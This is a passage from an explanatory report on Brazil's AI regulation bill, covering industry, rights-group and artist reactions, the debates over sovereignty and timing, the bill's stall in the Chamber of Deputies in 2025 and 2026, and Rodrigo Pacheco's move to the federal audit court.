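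Industry reaction to the result was mixed. On 5 December Gomes thanked the banking federation Febraban and the São Paulo industry federation Fiesp for supporting his text, and said the National Confederation of Industry broadly agreed with it but had recommendations. This is the rapporteur's own account, and he did not give the groups' reasons. Banks probably had less to fear than most businesses, since they would answer mainly to a regulator they already knew.

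Software companies had more to lose. In June, Abes had complained about the bill's length and its many duties. The final text was even longer, with at least 78 articles, but it partly met the complaint by dropping the mandatory first assessment and applying most duties to high-risk systems. Pontes, the CTIA's vice-chair, welcomed the bill but saw a danger for small firms. He said that if the law classified a harmless use as high risk, a large technology company could move the work to another country, while a Brazilian startup would bear the cost.

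Gomes counted the digital rights coalition Coalizão Direitos na Rede as a supporter and thanked Bruno Bioni, the director of Data Privacy Brasil, for helping with the report. Bioni's involvement suggests that at least one strong advocate of rights found the compromise acceptable, but he was not an independent judge because he had been one of the original jurists. The clearest loss for rights concerned employment. Humberto Costa wanted a person to review any algorithmic decision to dismiss or discipline an employee, but Gomes rejected the amendments on this and left the matter to future government policy.

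Artists were the most enthusiastic supporters of Gomes's text. Randolfe Rodrigues told the CTIA that the signatories of a letter supporting it included Gilberto Gil, Caetano Veloso, Chico Buarque, Marisa Monte and Fernanda Torres. The producer Paula Lavigne and the actor Paulo Betti came to the Senate to watch the vote. The artists cared about copyright, and the text would make AI developers disclose and pay for the protected works they used in training. Humberto Costa defended this by comparing creative work to the iron that a metalworks has to buy.

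The original bill had said little about copyright beyond its exception for data mining. The new rules therefore strengthened copyright holders' rights but imposed costs on developers. Izalci Lucas warned of serious problems if companies had to pay retroactively for data they had already used. Pontes thought developers might train their systems abroad and suggested letting each author choose whether to offer work free of charge. Senator Carlos Portinho had asked for a separate vote on copyright but withdrew the request as part of the agreement, which left the question for the Chamber.

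## Sovereignty, timing and the stalled bill, 2025 to 2026

On 20 December 2024, ten days after the Senate passed the AI bill, Pacheco held a press conference to review the year and his four years as Senate president. He mentioned the bill twice but did not say why Brazil needed it, according to a Senate news agency report reprinted by O Mundo Diplomático (2024). He first listed it among the legislative frameworks the Senate had delivered, with the sanitation law, the central bank's autonomy and the carbon market. He later included it among his own bills, with a vaccines law and a law on football companies.

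At the same press conference, he compared Brazil with other countries on tax, saying that the tax reform had brought it to a model that developed countries already used. That is an argument for catching up. He is not known to have made a similar comparison for AI, or to have said that Brazil should legislate before others do.

### The Brasília speech of June 2026

Pacheco gave his reasons more fully on 17 June 2026, when he closed the 7th Brasília Summit, an event on AI in public administration run by the newspaper Correio Braziliense and the business group Lide. The newspaper's report, *Pacheco defende marco legal para IA e alerta para riscos* (Bernardes, 2026), quotes one sentence of the speech and paraphrases the rest.

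Pacheco called AI one of the most important subjects for the country's future. He said Congress was responsible for making rules to provide legal certainty and protect society. In his view, politicians should concentrate on economic and social development rather than on debates that only feed crises and polarisation. He put AI among the subjects that need long-term planning, along with tax reform, sanitation, the central bank's autonomy, and investment in infrastructure and energy.

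Pacheco recalled setting up the committee of jurists and said the bill would establish principles on transparency, governance, levels of risk and responsibility. Brazil already had laws on the internet, data protection, startups and crypto-assets, and he thought AI needed one too because it affects the economy, public institutions and social relations. He said the country needed a legislative framework that could "begin this discipline and evolve over time".

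He also warned about the indiscriminate use of AI, especially combined with social media, and said that a lack of clear rules could threaten democracy, institutions and social coexistence. He said AI should support human activity but not replace people in decisions that require sensitivity and personal judgment, such as those of the courts. Finally, he stressed that civil society, experts and business should help improve the law so that innovation would serve the interests of Brazilian society.

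Part of this repeated the list from December 2024, when Pacheco was counting the bill as an achievement. By June 2026 it had spent more than a year in the Chamber and needed defending. The text the Senate passed would also be fairly weak against the social media danger that Pacheco singled out, because Gomes had taken social network algorithms off the high-risk list to win over the opposition.

The four earlier laws support the case for having a Brazilian law more than the case for passing one early. Brazil passed its data protection law in 2018, two years after the European Union adopted the regulation that served as its main model. The 2014 internet law is a better example of Brazil legislating early.

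A law that begins and then evolves is a reasonable answer to people who think it is too soon to get the rules right. Senator Eduardo Braga, leader of the MDB party, had similarly admitted on the Senate floor on 5 December 2024 that the law might not be perfect and would need updating. However, companies that expect the rules to change have less of the legal certainty that Pacheco promised in the same speech. Congress had also spent three years on the first version, so later ones might also be slow.

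### Who argued from sovereignty

People who want Brazil to legislate without waiting for other countries have claimed that Brazil has the right to set its own rules, that delay is harmful, and that an early law would give it influence abroad. The claim about delay is the only one that Pacheco clearly made.

In July 2024, Pacheco called it a mistake to leave AI without legislative oversight, and in June 2026 he linked the absence of rules to threats to democracy. He also made an economic argument as the Senate prepared to vote in December 2024, telling the television channel GloboNews that the bill would bring legal certainty, according to El Venezolano News' *En qué consiste la ley preventiva sobre la IA*. He is not known to have estimated what waiting costs or identified which harms an earlier law would have prevented.

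Pacheco seems to have taken Brazil's right to make its own rules for granted, and no known statement of his uses the word "sovereignty" about AI. He came closest during the dispute with Elon Musk in April 2024. *Head of Senate* (Craide, 2024) quotes him as saying that Congress could help to settle the debate by delivering "legislative frameworks", but he was talking about social networks. Craide also reported that the minister Alexandre Padilha, not Pacheco, called Musk's criticism an attack on "Brazilian sovereignty itself" and, in the same remarks, urged Congress to pass the AI bill.

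In July 2025, two of the jurists and a co-author wrote that a recent declaration by Brics, a group of large emerging economies, left no doubt that regulating and developing AI was an urgent exercise of sovereignty (Bioni, Mendes and Almeida, 2025). They said people in the debate feared that AI would worsen Brazil's inequalities and deepen its dependence on foreign technology.

Other politicians made the claim about influence. Carlos Viana, who chaired the CTIA, argued that Brazil should be among the first countries in the Americas with its own AI law and should share its experience with its partners in Mercosur, the South American trade bloc. Otherwise, he said in a speech transcribed by Senado Federal, the country risked falling behind again, as it had in parts of the traditional economy. According to Senado Federal, Braga called the bill pioneering in his speech of 5 December, though the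 EU had adopted its AI Act earlier that year.

Aguinaldo Ribeiro, the Chamber's rapporteur for the bill, spoke in August 2026 of a leading role for Brazil in the new digital economy, according to PB Agora's *Aguinaldo defende protagonismo do Brasil na nova economia digital* (2026). His claim is more about business than regulation. Viana at least described how Brazil would exert influence, by sharing its experience with neighbouring countries, but Brazil has not yet enacted the law and so has no experience of it to share.

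### What the bill would do for sovereignty

In *Soberania em Inteligência Artificial*, Belli (2024) defined AI sovereignty as a country's capacity to understand, develop and regulate AI systems, and argued that it requires more than regulation. His chapter appeared in a book that Cueva, Mendes and Bioni helped to edit, so the idea was familiar to the people who drafted Pacheco's bill.

Article 1 of the original text does not list sovereignty among the bill's aims. Digital Watch's *Brazil proposes a new framework for AI regulation* listed "data sovereignty" among the issues the bill was meant to address. However, this short summary is poor evidence for what the text contains, because it also said that the bill did not directly address bias, although the bill requires tests for discrimination.

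The provisions would mainly strengthen Brazil's capacity to regulate AI. The authority's powers to inspect, fine and suspend matter most for foreign companies that would otherwise follow only their home country's rules. The bill does much less for Brazil's capacity to develop AI, because its few innovation measures do not give Brazilian companies computing power or money.

Congress was dealing with computing power in a separate bill, Redata, which offers tax incentives for data centres. On the day of Pacheco's speech, Ribeiro told reporters at the same summit that he did not intend to add these incentives to the AI bill. The Chamber had already approved Redata, and it was awaiting a Senate vote after an earlier provisional measure had lapsed. *Relator do PL da IA pede prioridade para projeto que incentiva investimentos* (Sobreira, 2026) quoted Ribeiro as saying that he had asked Pacheco at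 another event to be Redata's "godfather" in the Senate. No reply from Pacheco is known.

The AI bill would help Brazil's sovereignty if that means being able to hold foreign companies to Brazilian rules, but it would do little by itself if sovereignty means depending less on foreign models and data centres. Even Redata might mostly attract foreign owners, putting the machines in Brazil without giving Brazilians control of them.

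### Too early, or too European?

Senator Marcos Pontes thought that strict rules would drive companies away. In an interview during the Senate debate, he told Congresso em Foco that the United States might pass a business-friendly law and invite companies from more restrictive countries to move there. He said, for example, that if Brazil's law treated everything in health care as high risk, nobody in the country would develop new systems for the sector, not even one that examines mammograms to help a doctor decide.

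Suppose a startup in Minas Gerais builds such a program. Under the original bill it would be high risk, so the startup would have the same duties as the maker of the CV-ranking program. Those duties would cost money to meet, but they would not ban the program. Moving to the United States would probably not avoid them if the startup still wanted to sell to Brazilian hospitals, since they apply to systems on the Brazilian market. Pontes's argument is stronger for a startup that mainly wants to sell abroad, because it could avoid the rules altogether by leaving Brazil.

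Other critics thought the bill was too European. An opinion writer on the news site RedeGN asked whether Brazil would write a coherent law of its own or once again make a clumsy tropical version of a European one. In autumn 2025 Ronaldo Caiado, the governor of Goiás, said that Brazil should prioritise sovereignty and called the bill a step backwards. He said it followed a model that its creator, the European Union, was already giving up, Correio Braziliense (2025) reported. Only a few months earlier, two of the bill's drafters had used sovereignty to argue for regulation. Caiado overstated the EU's retreat, as it had not repealed its AI Act.

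Pacheco is not known to have replied to either objection, but two speeches at the jurists' seminar in June 2022, recorded in the Senado Federal minutes, suggest a partial reply. Mendes said that more than twenty hours of public hearings had shown how inequality, discrimination and structural racism in Brazil could worsen the risks of AI, and that the committee would have to take this into account. The bill's protection against indirect discrimination fits that concern. Cueva pointed out that PL 21/2020, the Chamber's short bill, had also drawn on the European proposal and had borrowed the idea of many separate regulators from the United States. Choosing the Chamber's bill would therefore not have avoided foreign models. Critics of the jurists' version would do better to say which European rules don't suit Brazil.

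In May 2026, the business newspaper Empresas & Negócios (2026) warned that a law meant to provide predictability could create uncertainty instead if the Chamber left the text unchanged. This criticism accepts Pacheco's aim of legal certainty but questions whether the bill would achieve it.

International events did not settle the question of timing. Senado Notícias' *Descartada em encontro de EUA e China, regulação da IA é analisada* (2026) reported that Donald Trump and Xi Jinping had ruled out AI regulation at their meeting in late September 2026. Brazil might therefore wait a very long time if it waited for the two leading AI powers to regulate first. But the same news also supports Pontes's argument, because companies that dislike Brazilian rules could still go elsewhere.

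### The bill in the Chamber

The Chamber received the bill in March 2025. Its president, Hugo Motta, ordered a special committee for it in early April, Congresso em Foco reported, and Ribeiro became the rapporteur.

More than a year later the Chamber had still not voted. By May 2026 the federal government had added a companion bill to create the SIA, the national system of AI regulators, according to Empresas & Negócios. This dealt with Senator Amin's constitutional objection but made the AI law depend on two bills.

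On 9 June 2026 Motta ruled out a vote that week because Ribeiro had not finished his report, overdue bills were blocking the floor agenda, and Motta wanted to talk to the Senate first, according to *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado* (Lins, 2026). Pacheco had given the Senate the last word by filing a new bill there in 2023, and by 2026 this advantage had become one of the reasons for delay. Without an agreement, the deputies could spend months on amendments that the senators would then reject.

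Pacheco's speech at the Brasília Summit eight days later did not bring a quick vote. In mid-July, Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026) reported that Congress had put off the vote until after the October elections. In the meantime, companies had no general AI law to follow but had to comply with the TSE's campaign rules.

On 1 October the bill was still in the Chamber, with 37 others attached to it for joint examination, according to Senado Notícias. Congress was considering separate proposals on AI in the public sector and on using AI to monitor men who abuse women. The number of attached bills suggests deputies were interested in the subject, but they also gave Ribeiro more to reconcile.

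There is no known vote on the AI bill in November or early December, after the elections. Vilanova (2026), in *Câmara aprova PL que permite regulação das big techs no Brasil*, reported on 3 December that the Chamber had approved a different technology bill and sent it to the Senate. That bill is meant to increase competition in digital markets and stop large platforms from favouring their own products. The deputies were evidently able to pass rules for technology companies after the elections, so the campaign can't fully explain why the AI bill was still waiting. If they do not vote on it before their term ends, the decision will fall to the Chamber that takes office in February 2027.

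### Pacheco's move to the audit court

By then Pacheco had left Congress. The Senate approved him for the TCU on 1 September 2026, and the Chamber followed the next day by 404 votes to 61, according to Gazeta de Novo's *Rodrigo Pacheco, ex-presidente do Senado, será ministro do TCU* (2026). He replaced Bruno Dantas, who had left for the private sector.

Pacheco took office as a TCU minister on 30 September, aged 49. Crítica's *Rodrigo Pacheco toma posse como ministro do TCU* (2026) noted that he had also been a possible candidate for the Supreme Court and for governor of Minas Gerais, but had decided not to run for governor. The TCU's nine ministers can serve until they are 75, so he could remain for about 25 years.

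The move ended his role as a legislator a few months before his Senate term was due to finish. If the Chamber amends the AI bill and returns it to the Senate, he will not be there to negotiate or vote on it.

Pacheco may still deal with AI at the TCU, which audits the federal government. Jornal de Brasília's *TCU reúne Três Poderes para fechar regras de uso da IA* (2026) reported that in November 2026 the court was preparing a forum at which the three branches of government would agree on ethical limits and data protection for AI in public services. The forum was the idea of another TCU minister, Augusto Nardes, according to Plateia's *TCU reúne três poderes em Brasília para definir as regras e limites* (2026). Pacheco has made no known public statement on AI since he joined the court.
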